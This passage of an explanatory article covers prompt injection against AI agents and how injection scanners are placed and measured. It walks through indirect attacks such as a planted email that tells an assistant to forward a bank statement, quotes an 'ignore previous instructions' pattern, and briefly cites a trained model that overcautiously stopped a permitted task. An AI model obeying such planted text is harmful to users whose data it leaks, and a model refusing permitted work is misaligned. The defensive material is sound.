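# Scanning the inputs and outputs of AI agents for prompt injection, and how detection is measured

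## How planted instructions reach an agent and where a scanner can stand

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes instructions into text the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, the user's. The term dates from 2022. Companies now sell AI agents, which use a language model to read email, browse the web, edit files and make payments for a user. The attack matters more for these agents because strangers can put text in an inbox or on a web page. One common defence is to place automatic checks, or scanners, around the agent. Some examine text the agent is about to read, and others examine what it is about to do or say.

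### The agent loop

A language model takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a chat product, the context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The model has no other input and cannot act on the world by itself.

Tools make up for both limits. A tool is ordinary software, such as a mail search or a payment function, whose name and description the developer places in the context. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* describes the sequence. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the output, called the tool result, to the end of the conversation, and sends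 the whole conversation back. The model then produces either another tool call, which starts the round again, or a final answer, which ends it. Simon Willison, who helped popularise the term "prompt injection", defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Because the model never runs anything itself, other software handles every request and result and can inspect them on the way.

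Suppose a user asks an agent to read the inbox and pay the electricity bill. The model calls the mail tool, which returns the text of ten unread emails. The model finds the bill among them, calls the payment tool with the supplier's account and the amount, receives a confirmation, and writes a final answer saying that the bill is paid. Now suppose that a stranger sent one of the other nine emails and included an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. That instruction enters the context with the rest of the inbox. The model may well ignore it. If it does not, its next tool call is an email with the statement attached, and the program will execute that call just as it executes the payment.

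### Direct and indirect injection

The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the attack into the prompt, for example to get around content restrictions or extract the developer's hidden instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave an early account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They observed that people had previously assumed the attacker and the user were the same person. Once an application fetches outside text and adds it to the context, anyone who can write that text can plant instructions for the model. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and test applications of their own.

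Greshake and colleagues sort the routes by how the text arrives. An attacker can leave it on a web page, in a social media post or in a public code repository and wait for a search to retrieve it. Bing's assistant could read the page open in the user's browser, and text planted on that page worked even when the user couldn't see it. An attacker can also send the text, most simply by email. In a third route, the victim copies a passage from the attacker's site and pastes it into the chat. This case is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because the planted text arrives in the user's own message although the user means no harm. Greshake and colleagues also point out that an assistant able to both read and send email could pass planted text on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

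Indirect injection can affect a system that has no tools. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV asking for approval. If the system has tools, an injection can cause a wrong action as well as a wrong score. In the threat model of *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the attacker controls part of what some tool returns, such as a calendar entry, a product review or a table cell, but cannot alter the user's request, the agent or the scanner.

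### Why position does not separate instructions from data

A model can obey instructions in an email even though the program running it can distinguish the user's text from the mail tool's. Developers pass this distinction on to the model by labeling each part of the context as system, user, assistant or tool text, and they train models to treat tool text as information with no authority to give commands.

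However, the labels are more tokens in the same stream. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the submitted text as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it uses all of its context in a single operation, predicting the next token, so he doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely. He has the same doubt about detectors, because they too try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that lacks one.

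In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when they carried the correct label, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. The scores therefore depended on the style of the passage, and the label hardly mattered. This was one conversation on one fairly small model, but the pattern recurred in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack also succeeded far more often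 where the probes measured the most confusion about roles (70%) than where they measured the least (2%).

Models resist many plain attempts. When Ye and colleagues hid a simple fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it in 0–2% of trials, and one obeyed it in 26%. They argue that current defences rely largely on recognising familiar attacks, which would leave a model exposed to unfamiliar ones. In the inbox example, the mail tool's label gives some protection, but the outcome also depends on how the stranger worded the sentence.

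### The scan points

Text enters or leaves an agent at seven places, and a scanner can be placed at each. Inbound scans check text before it enters the agent's context, and outbound scans check the agent's output before it takes effect.

| Direction | Scan point | What passes there in the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound | User message | The request to read the inbox and pay the bill |
| Inbound | Tool description | The text explaining what the mail and payment tools do |
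| Inbound | Tool result | The ten emails, including the planted sentence |
| Inbound | Subagent's report | A second agent's summary of the inbox |
| Outbound | Tool call | The payment, or the email that would carry the bank statement away |
| Outbound | Instruction to a subagent | A request that a second agent search the inbox for bills |
| Outbound | Final answer | The message that the bill is paid |

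Scanning the user message is the natural check for direct injection, but here it would find nothing wrong because the planted sentence first appears in the tool result. If a scanner misses the sentence there and the model follows it, the tool call is the last place to stop the bank statement from being sent.

Developers can easily overlook tool descriptions, since they often think of them as part of their own program. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds these descriptions into the system prompt, so whoever writes them adds text to the part of the context meant to carry the most authority. This is harmless when developers write their own descriptions, but many agents now discover outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and those descriptions come from whoever runs the tool. A blog post by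 lbeurerkellner (2025) warned that users usually don't see this text. Under the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), descriptions of a tool's behaviour are untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A later post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that annotations, the short notes on how a tool behaves, are only hints, and that each client must decide how much weight to give them.

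Subagents add two more points where a scanner can check text. An agent with a large task can hand part of it to a second agent and wait for a report. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with a check when the task is delegated and another when the subagent returns its report. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of a user message, so any task in it looks authorised. A check can therefore compare the task with the human user's request only at the moment of delegation. The check on return is there because the subagent may have read planted text partway through its work. The table uses the main agent's perspective, so it treats a delegated instruction as outbound, although the instruction is inbound for the subagent.

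Products cover different subsets of these points. Microsoft's Foundry service offers four for agents: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. The Microsoft Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such checks, defines eight, including the start and end of a session, the full context before each call to the model, and the model's reply before the program acts on it.

A scanner also has to be placed where the text passes, and the agent loop has to wait for its result. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that in a chain of agents, the company's input checks run only for the first agent and its output checks only for the one that produces the final answer. A developer who wants to check the tool calls in between must attach separate checks to the tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails* notes that the input check runs alongside the model by default to save time, so tools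 may already have run when it flags something. Developers can switch to a mode that makes the model wait for the check. They can't add a scan everywhere, though. Anthropic runs its web search and web fetch tools on its own servers, and the model has usually processed the results before the developer's program receives anything, so only Anthropic can scan those results on their way to the model.

### Opposite names for the same direction

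The word "input" means different things in different products and papers. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) places two checks between an agent and its tools. The "Tool-Input Firewall" examines the arguments the agent sends to a tool, and the "Tool-Output Firewall" examines the results the tool returns. Anthropic's coding agent has an "input layer" that examines tool results and an "output layer" that examines actions. The paper's terms are relative to the tool and Anthropic's are relative to the agent, so the two "input" checks scan data moving in opposite directions. OpenAI's agent software uses both conventions. Its "input guardrails" check the user's message, while its "input tool guardrails" check the outgoing tool call. "Inbound" and "outbound" avoid this ambiguity as long as both words refer to the agent. In those terms, the Tool-Input Firewall is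 an outbound scan and Anthropic's input layer is an inbound one.

### What follows a flag

A flag has no effect until the surrounding program responds to it, and the choice of response largely decides what a mistaken flag costs.

The simplest response is to drop the flagged text, but this can also remove content the agent needs. If the mail tool delivers all ten emails as a single result, dropping it removes the electricity bill along with the planted sentence, and the agent cannot finish the job. By default, OpenAI's guardrail library blocks the offending call or result and lets the agent continue, so the agent can at least explain the gap to the user.

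A scanner can instead rewrite the text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give a second language model the user's task and the tool result. It removes whatever looks like an injected instruction and passes on the rest, so the agent can still receive the bill. They also rewrite outgoing tool calls to remove private information that the task does not seem to need, but found that this sometimes removed details the task did need.

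Adding a warning is less disruptive. Anthropic's input layer leaves the suspect result intact and adds a note instructing the model to treat the content with suspicion and keep to the user's request. A false alarm therefore does little harm. But the planted sentence still reaches the model, so the defence depends on the model following the note.

An outbound scan can block an agent's action. In Anthropic's coding agent, the model receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. Other systems stop the whole run.

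The last option is to ask a person. OpenAI's software can pause before a sensitive tool call, store the state of the run and resume when someone approves or rejects the call, possibly much later. Anthropic's agent asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and shuts down if no user is available. But Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of ordinary permission requests, and it worries that people who click "approve" all day stop looking at what they approve.

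Scanning requires no change to the model or the agent's design, and Liu considers detectors the easiest defence to adopt for that reason. The two other main families of defence each require one of these changes. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in tool results, or they can redesign the agent so that the component that plans actions never reads untrusted text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe such a redesign as effective but laborious, and say it often reduces the number of tasks the agent completes.

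## How a scanner's errors are measured and what they cost

A scanner can miss an injected item or raise a false alarm on a benign one. The *detection rate* is the share of injected items that the scanner flags, and the *miss rate* is the share it lets through. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign items that it flags. A scanner that flagged every text would have a perfect detection rate, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

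### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors return a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging an input or output. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, a manual page for a commercial filter, describes a score from 1 to 99, where low numbers mean a likely injection. Blocking every prompt that scores under 50 stops more attacks than blocking only those under 20, but it also blocks more legitimate prompts. Cloudflare recommends logging matches without blocking them at first, reading the logged prompts to adjust the threshold, and then turning on blocking.

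The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, or AUROC. This area equals the probability that the scanner gives a randomly chosen injected item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

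The area measures how well a detector ranks items, but a working agent needs a decision about each one. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, point out that a detector can rank attacks correctly on average and still miss many of them when its threshold is set to flag few benign items. Liu ran fifteen detectors on tool results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and one of them, PIGuard, had an area of 0.83. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injected results and flagged 20.0% of the benign ones. When the threshold was raised until only 1% of the benign results were flagged, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. A few benign results scored higher than almost all of the injected ones, so raising the threshold to avoid flagging benign results also let almost all of the attacks through.

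That 2.1% is PIGuard's *detection at 1% false positives*. This measure compares detectors at the same false positive rate, but it slightly overstates how well they would perform in use. Liu chose each detector's threshold using the same benign results he then scored it on, while a company has to choose its threshold before the traffic arrives. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, fixed their thresholds in advance on training data. With thresholds set this way, one of their detectors flagged 12% to 32% of harmless agent sessions in familiar kinds of work, and 50% to 72% in kinds of work whose tools were missing from its training data.

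### When attacks are rare

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 benign tool results and 10 injected ones. A scanner that detects 82% of injections with a 1% false positive rate, about the best result on AgentDojo in Liu's study, raises 100 false alarms and about 8 true ones. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real, is only about 7%.

On a balanced test of 1,000 benign and 1,000 injected results, the same scanner would raise 10 false alarms and 820 true ones, for a precision of almost 99%. Its accuracy, the share of results it classifies correctly, would be 90.5%. Accuracy is a useless guide when attacks are rare. In the first example, the scanner classifies about 99.0% of results correctly, but a scanner that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

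If π is the share of items that are injected, then

precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

When π is small, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the scanner would have to flag only about 0.08% of benign results while still catching 82% of injections. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) made an early case for judging injection detectors at low false positive rates, and scored them at 0.1%. Its own detector caught 65.3% of injections at that rate, and an earlier one from Meta caught 9.4%. In the example, the PromptShield detector would raise ten false alarms and six or seven true ones.

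Published tests rarely resemble these conditions. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that check agents' tool-call records for signs of hijacking, and attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. They calculated that their own detector, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of 7.6% if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended heavily on which harmless sessions they used. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of a group designed to be difficult, so its precision was 11.7% with only the ordinary sessions and 3.9% with only the difficult ones.

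Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a high F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, can hide the same effect. Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on its test set. Its precision would be 89.3% if one input in ten were an injection, but 7.0% if one in a thousand were. It is usually unclear which rate applies to a given agent because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, the share of attacked sessions in real use is probably small but unknown.

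### How false alarms build up over a task

An agent may scan dozens of texts before it finishes a task, and one false alarm can be enough to spoil the work. If each benign scan has probability f of raising an alarm and the scans are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in n scans is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

At a 1% false positive rate, a task with 10 scans has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, a task with 50 has a 39% chance, and a task with 100 has a 63% chance. Keeping that chance to 5% over 50 scans requires a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

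Liu's data can be used to check this formula. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls with no attack present and collected 339 benign results from 97 tasks, an average of 3.5 per task. He did the same with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service work, and got 1,533 results from 675 tasks, or 2.3 per task. He counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results. The predictions below apply the formula to these averages.

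| Detector | Benchmark | False positive rate per result | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | τ-bench | 11.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |

The formula works well for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo but predicts too many blocked tasks elsewhere. Some overestimate is expected, because tasks differ in length and the formula treats them all as average. But the three AgentDojo rows come from the same 97 tasks, so task length cannot explain the differences between them. Prompt Guard 1 flagged the largest share of results but blocked the fewest tasks, so more of its false alarms must have fallen within the same tasks. This is probably because a detector gives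 similar scores to similar texts, so a task that calls one tool several times tends to get several false alarms or none.

Clustering lowers the number of blocked tasks, but it also means the failures aren't random. One AgentDojo tool returns a short message confirming a password change, and PIGuard gave that message the highest possible injection score. A user who asks for a password change would probably trigger the same false alarm on every attempt.

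This calculation assumes that a flag stops the user's task. If a flag only adds a warning, the same formula gives the share of tasks with an unnecessary warning.

### What a rate counts

A false positive rate of 1% can mean 1% of texts, tool results, actions or whole tasks. If a mail tool returns ten emails per result, a scanner that reads the emails one by one and wrongly flags 1% of them will flag about 10% of the results. Two vendors could therefore correctly report 1% and 10% for the same scanner.

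Detection rates also depend on the unit counted. For indirect injection, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) counts an instruction embedded in a host document, because attacks arrive in that form. Giving a detector the instruction alone, without the surrounding email or web page, is a different test. Abbasi and colleagues score the record of an entire session after it has ended, so their detection rate measures how many hijacked sessions can be identified afterwards, too late to stop any action.

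Researchers also have to decide which verdicts count as a catch. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested scanners on proposed agent actions, including 560 that they should have blocked. The scanners could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which passes the decision to a person. One language model used as a judge chose "review" for 47 of the 560. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The lower figure is fair only if someone reviews those cases.

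Tests of a complete agent usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. They often add *benign utility*, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and *utility under attack*, the same share during an attack. The attack success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Suppose one attack works on its only try and another fails all nine times. Pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 10%, while averaging the two attacks' rates gives 50%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes these two figures. It also counts an attack that adapts over several steps as one trial with a fixed budget, since the steps are not independent attacks.

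### Detection and attack success

A miss does no harm if the agent ignores the planted text. For a scanner that blocks whatever it flags,

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed injections that the agent obeys.

If a model follows 2% of injections, the upper end for most models in Ye and colleagues' web-page test, a scanner that misses 18% of injections would lower the attack success rate to about 0.4%, provided the missed injections are no more likely to work than the rest. A scanner that misses half would lower it to 1%. Both results look excellent even though the first scanner is far better, and the difference would be plain only with a model that follows injections more often. Shire and Kim measure the detector alone because the attack success rate also depends on how often the model follows injections, and it leaves out the benign inputs that the detector blocks.

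The detection rate counts harmless and dangerous injections equally, even though the injections a scanner misses may be the ones most likely to work.

It is unclear whether an outbound scan should be expected to detect an injection that the agent ignored. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. On recorded AgentDojo sessions, with an open model as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the sessions in which an attack had succeeded, 21.2% of those in which an attack had failed and 17.3% of those with no attack. Its detection rate would look poor if every session containing an injection were counted. But in the failed attacks the agent hadn't done what the attacker wanted, so a monitor that judges only actions had little to flag. An inbound scanner should flag the injected text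 whether or not the attack succeeds.

### Combining two scanners

Developers often add a second scanner, hoping it will catch attacks the first one misses. Suppose each scanner misses 20% of attacks and either can block an attack on its own, so an attack gets through only if both miss it. The pair then misses 4% of attacks (20% × 20%) if the scanners' errors are independent, but still misses 20% if both scanners miss the same attacks.

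Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula in a study of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 20%, this comes to 4% plus 16% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

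Yang measured how often two scanners missed the same attacks, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% and a language model judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. Pairing judges from different companies hardly helped. The judges may share a flaw, or some attacks may be hard for every judge, and Yang could not tell which. The test found no link between the rules' errors and the judge's, but this does not prove that they are independent. Yang's attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knew both scanners could look for actions that both miss.

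Adding a scanner that makes different errors from a judge helps little if the scanner misses too much. The rule set missed 52.9% of a group of cloud-computing actions it was not written for, so it would let through about half of whatever a judge missed. Improving one scanner can also leave the combined result unchanged. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when "review" counted as a miss. But when the original rules were combined with any three of the judges, the extra pack caught nothing that they had all missed.

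When either scanner can block, adding a second one reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Two scanners that each flag 1% of benign items will together flag just under 2% if their errors are independent. A developer can instead have the second scanner review only what the first has flagged, and block only when both agree. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but an attack that gets past either scanner gets through. The table shows both arrangements for two scanners that each miss 20% of attacks and flag 1% of benign items.

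| Arrangement | Misses, independent errors | Misses, identical errors | False positives, independent errors | False positives, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can block | 4% | 20% | 1.99% | 1% |
| Second reviews the first's flags | 36% | 20% | 0.01% | 1% |

If errors are independent, the first arrangement gives 199 false alarms and between nine and ten true ones on the 10,000 benign and 10 injected results. The second gives one false alarm and about six true ones. Which is better depends on whether missing an attack or interrupting a user does more harm.

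Real combinations fall between these extremes. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) added rules and a behavioural check to a judge and raised an alarm if any of them detected an attack. With the model Qwen3 as judge, the detection rate rose from 43.4% to 55.2% and the false positive rate from 2.2% to 11.6%. With Gemma 4, which already caught everything the rules caught, the additions produced only more false alarms. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, also tries a majority vote among several detectors, which reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) chooses which detectors to run on each input. Their errors differ enough to make this worthwhile, although misses from several detectors are concentrated in one category of attack.

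All this arithmetic assumes that the scanners see the same text. If one scanner changes the text, the next receives a different input, and testing each scanner separately may not predict how they perform together. Combining the results of each layer tested alone suggested that Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

### How much a small test can establish

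A scanner that catches 8 of 10 attacks and one that catches 80 of 100 have the same detection rate, but the second result is much firmer evidence. The Wilson interval, which *Cortex* uses for attack success, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For an observed share p in N independent trials, its limits are

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 of 10 the range is 49% to 94%, and for 80 of 100 it is 71% to 87%. The simpler textbook formula fails when events are rare. When a second annotator disagreed with one of the 200 "benign" labels that Shire and Kim had checked, the simple formula would have put the lower limit of the error rate below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 2.8%.

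The detection rate at 1% false positives has an extra source of uncertainty, because the threshold depends on only a few benign items. Liu used 585 benign results to set the thresholds for one AgentDojo test, so each threshold depended on about six of them. In that test, one language model judge caught 55.3% of injections. The interval was wide, from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few benign results with high scores made the judge's threshold unstable.

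A test with zero observed errors only puts an upper bound on the true error rate. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after zero events in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". As *ANI-Gamut* (2026) notes in its plan for testing agents that operate networks, a claim that harm occurs in under 1% of runs needs a few hundred runs without harm.

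The best detector in Liu's study raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 benign results. By the rule of three, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, a task with 50 scans would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm. Abbasi and colleagues apply the same caution to precision. One of their detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, which implies a precision of 100%, but with a sample of that size the true precision could be as low as about 77% if 2% of sessions are attacked.

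These bounds assume that trials are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. Running the same attack on the same task a hundred times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies on that task but gives little information about other tasks. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, looked for a telltale sequence of tool calls in 141 successful attacks on agents with a memory and found it in none. If the 141 attacks are treated as independent, the upper bound on the share containing the sequence is 2.7%. But they came from only about nine distinct set-ups, and counting set-ups instead raises the bound to 29.9%.

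The usual remedy is to treat all runs of one scenario as a single group. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) does this with a bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random thousands of times and records how much the result changes. The method fails when every group has the same result. If no attack succeeded in any group, for example, every draw also contains zero successes, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point. *Cortex* warns against reading such an interval as proof that the true rate is zero.

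## Scanning what the agent reads

The electricity bill in the inbox example contains an instruction to pay a given amount to a given account by a given date. The agent has to follow that instruction because paying the bill is its task, but it has to ignore the instruction in the planted email. Inbound scanners differ mainly in the information they use to tell the two apart. Some use only the text, some also use the user's request, and some measure how the text affects a language model.

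### Legitimate instructions in data

Harmless tool results often contain instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and gets back advice such as "use active voice for clarity". A website may respond to a password change by telling the user to enter a code it has just emailed them.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, show what happens when an agent stops acting on such text. They asked a model to change a password, before and after training it to resist injections. The original model fetched the code it needed with its tools and finished the job. The trained model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish without help. The experiment tested a trained model, not a scanner, but a scanner that removed the website's message would cause a similar failure.

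Detecting instructions is therefore different from detecting injections. Whether a text contains an instruction depends only on the text, but whether that instruction is an injection also depends on what the user asked for. A request to send the latest bank statement to an outside address is an attack in the inbox example, but it would be routine if the user had told the agent to send their accountant whatever the accountant's email asks for.

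Jia and colleagues compare each text with the instruction that has authority over it, which for a tool result is the user's request. A text is *misaligned* if it contains an instruction that tries to override the user's task, *aligned* if its instruction is consistent with the task, and *non-instruction* if it contains neither kind of instruction. Meta chose a narrower target for Prompt Guard 2, a widely used detector. According to its documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful.

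The table applies these targets to emails the agent might find while looking for the bill.

| Email | Contains an instruction | Explicitly overrides earlier instructions | Appears to depart from the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grocery receipt | No | No | No |
| The genuine electricity bill | Yes | No | No |
| A message telling the assistant to drop its task and forward the bank statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
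| A polite request to forward the bank statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| A forged bill with the attacker's account number | Yes | No | No |

The forged bill and the genuine one have the same answers in every column, so telling them apart requires outside information, such as the account number on last month's bill.

### Pattern rules

The simplest scanner compares the text with a list of patterns, usually regular expressions, each of which can match many different strings. One pattern might match "ignore" or "disregard" followed within a few words by "previous instructions". The scanner returns every pattern that matched, often with a severity rating that the surrounding program turns into a verdict. Pattern matching is fast because no model has to run, and a developer can see exactly which words caused a flag.

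Rules work best when attackers use familiar wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a rules-only scanner on three public collections of attacks. The scanner caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked such wording. Paraphrased attacks and attacks in other languages also get past the rules. Rules would also flag a harmless newsletter that quotes a well-known attack phrase.

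A rule set would probably catch the inbox message that tells the assistant to drop its task, but not the polite request. Adding a rule for "bank statement" would catch both, but it would also flag much of the legitimate email from the user's bank.

### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of benign and injected text. Protect AI's detectors, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 all build on DeBERTa, a family of language models from Microsoft that analyse text without generating any. The calculation has four steps:

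1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens.
2. The model, called an encoder, represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the list over several layers, using the other tokens as context. The word "ignore" therefore gets different numbers in "ignore this warning" and in an attack.
3. A final layer condenses the result into one raw score for each label, z_benign and z_injection.
4. The program converts these into a probability of injection, e^z_injection / (e^z_benign + e^z_injection), and flags the text if the probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

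In the usual set-up the classifier receives only the text to be scanned. The user's request plays no part in the score.

#### Long inputs

Each encoder accepts a limited number of tokens. Among the detectors Liu tested, the limit was 512 for PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's models, and as high as 2,048 for some newer ones. Most ignore any text past their limit. If the ten emails average 300 tokens each, the mail tool's result has about 3,000 tokens. A scanner that stops at 512 reads the first email and most of the second, so it would miss a sentence planted in the seventh, however it is worded.

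Meta recommends splitting long text into segments and scanning them in parallel. This inbox needs six. A segment boundary may cut the planted sentence in half. Sheltron, a classifier with 68 million parameters, avoids this with overlapping windows. Each window holds 1,024 tokens and a new one starts every 768, so the inbox needs four windows. Neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, so any passage up to about that length fits entirely inside at least one of them.

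The highest score from any window becomes the score for the whole text. This lets a single planted sentence trigger an alarm in a long document, but it also gives a long document more chances of a false alarm. If each of six windows has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the document has a 5.9% chance.

Scanning each email separately avoids the cut-off and most of the splitting. It also identifies which email caused the flag, so the program can hold back that email and still deliver the bill.

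#### Words and formats that mislead classifiers

A classifier learns whatever separates attacks from benign text in its training data, which may not separate them elsewhere. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave Protect AI's second DeBERTa detector a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector put most of its weight on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. To measure this problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 benign texts that each contain one to three words common in attacks. Four open detectors classified fewer than 60% of them correctly, when random guessing would get 50%.

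Their own detector, InjecGuard, was an early version of PIGuard. They first trained it on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged showed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of those tokens, then added the texts to the training data.

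This procedure finds misleading words, but formatting can also mislead a detector, and it caused many of PIGuard's false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Removing tables, badges and links from software documentation cut PIGuard's false positive rate on that documentation from 24.6% to 5.6%.

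Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the company's second detector as a detector for English text and advises against using it on system prompts because it raises false alarms. Tool descriptions may also cause false alarms, since they too consist largely of instructions to the model.

#### Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2 is one of the scanners in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's open-source set of safeguards for agents. It comes in two sizes, which Meta calls 86M and 22M after their approximate parameter counts.

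Meta changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Meta added a penalty based on energy, normally defined as −log(e^z_benign + e^z_injection), where the z terms are the classifier's raw scores for the two labels. Energy is strongly negative when at least one raw score is very high, and the penalty applies when this happens on a benign text. This is meant to stop the classifier from fitting the benign training examples too closely. Meta reports that text resembling known attacks now reliably gets the highest scores, and that detection at 1% false positives rose from 21.2% to 97.5% on its private jailbreak test.

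With its narrow target, Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on the tool results that Jia and colleagues collected, but it missed 70% to 100% of the misaligned instructions, depending on the kind of application. Many of these presumably had no wording about overriding other instructions. Prompt Guard 2 would probably miss the polite request for a bank statement for the same reason, because out of context the request looks like ordinary office mail.

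On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, Meta took 92.4 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens with the larger model and 19.3 milliseconds with the smaller one. The larger model would need about 0.55 seconds to scan the six segments of the inbox one after another, and less in parallel.

#### Labels for where the text came from

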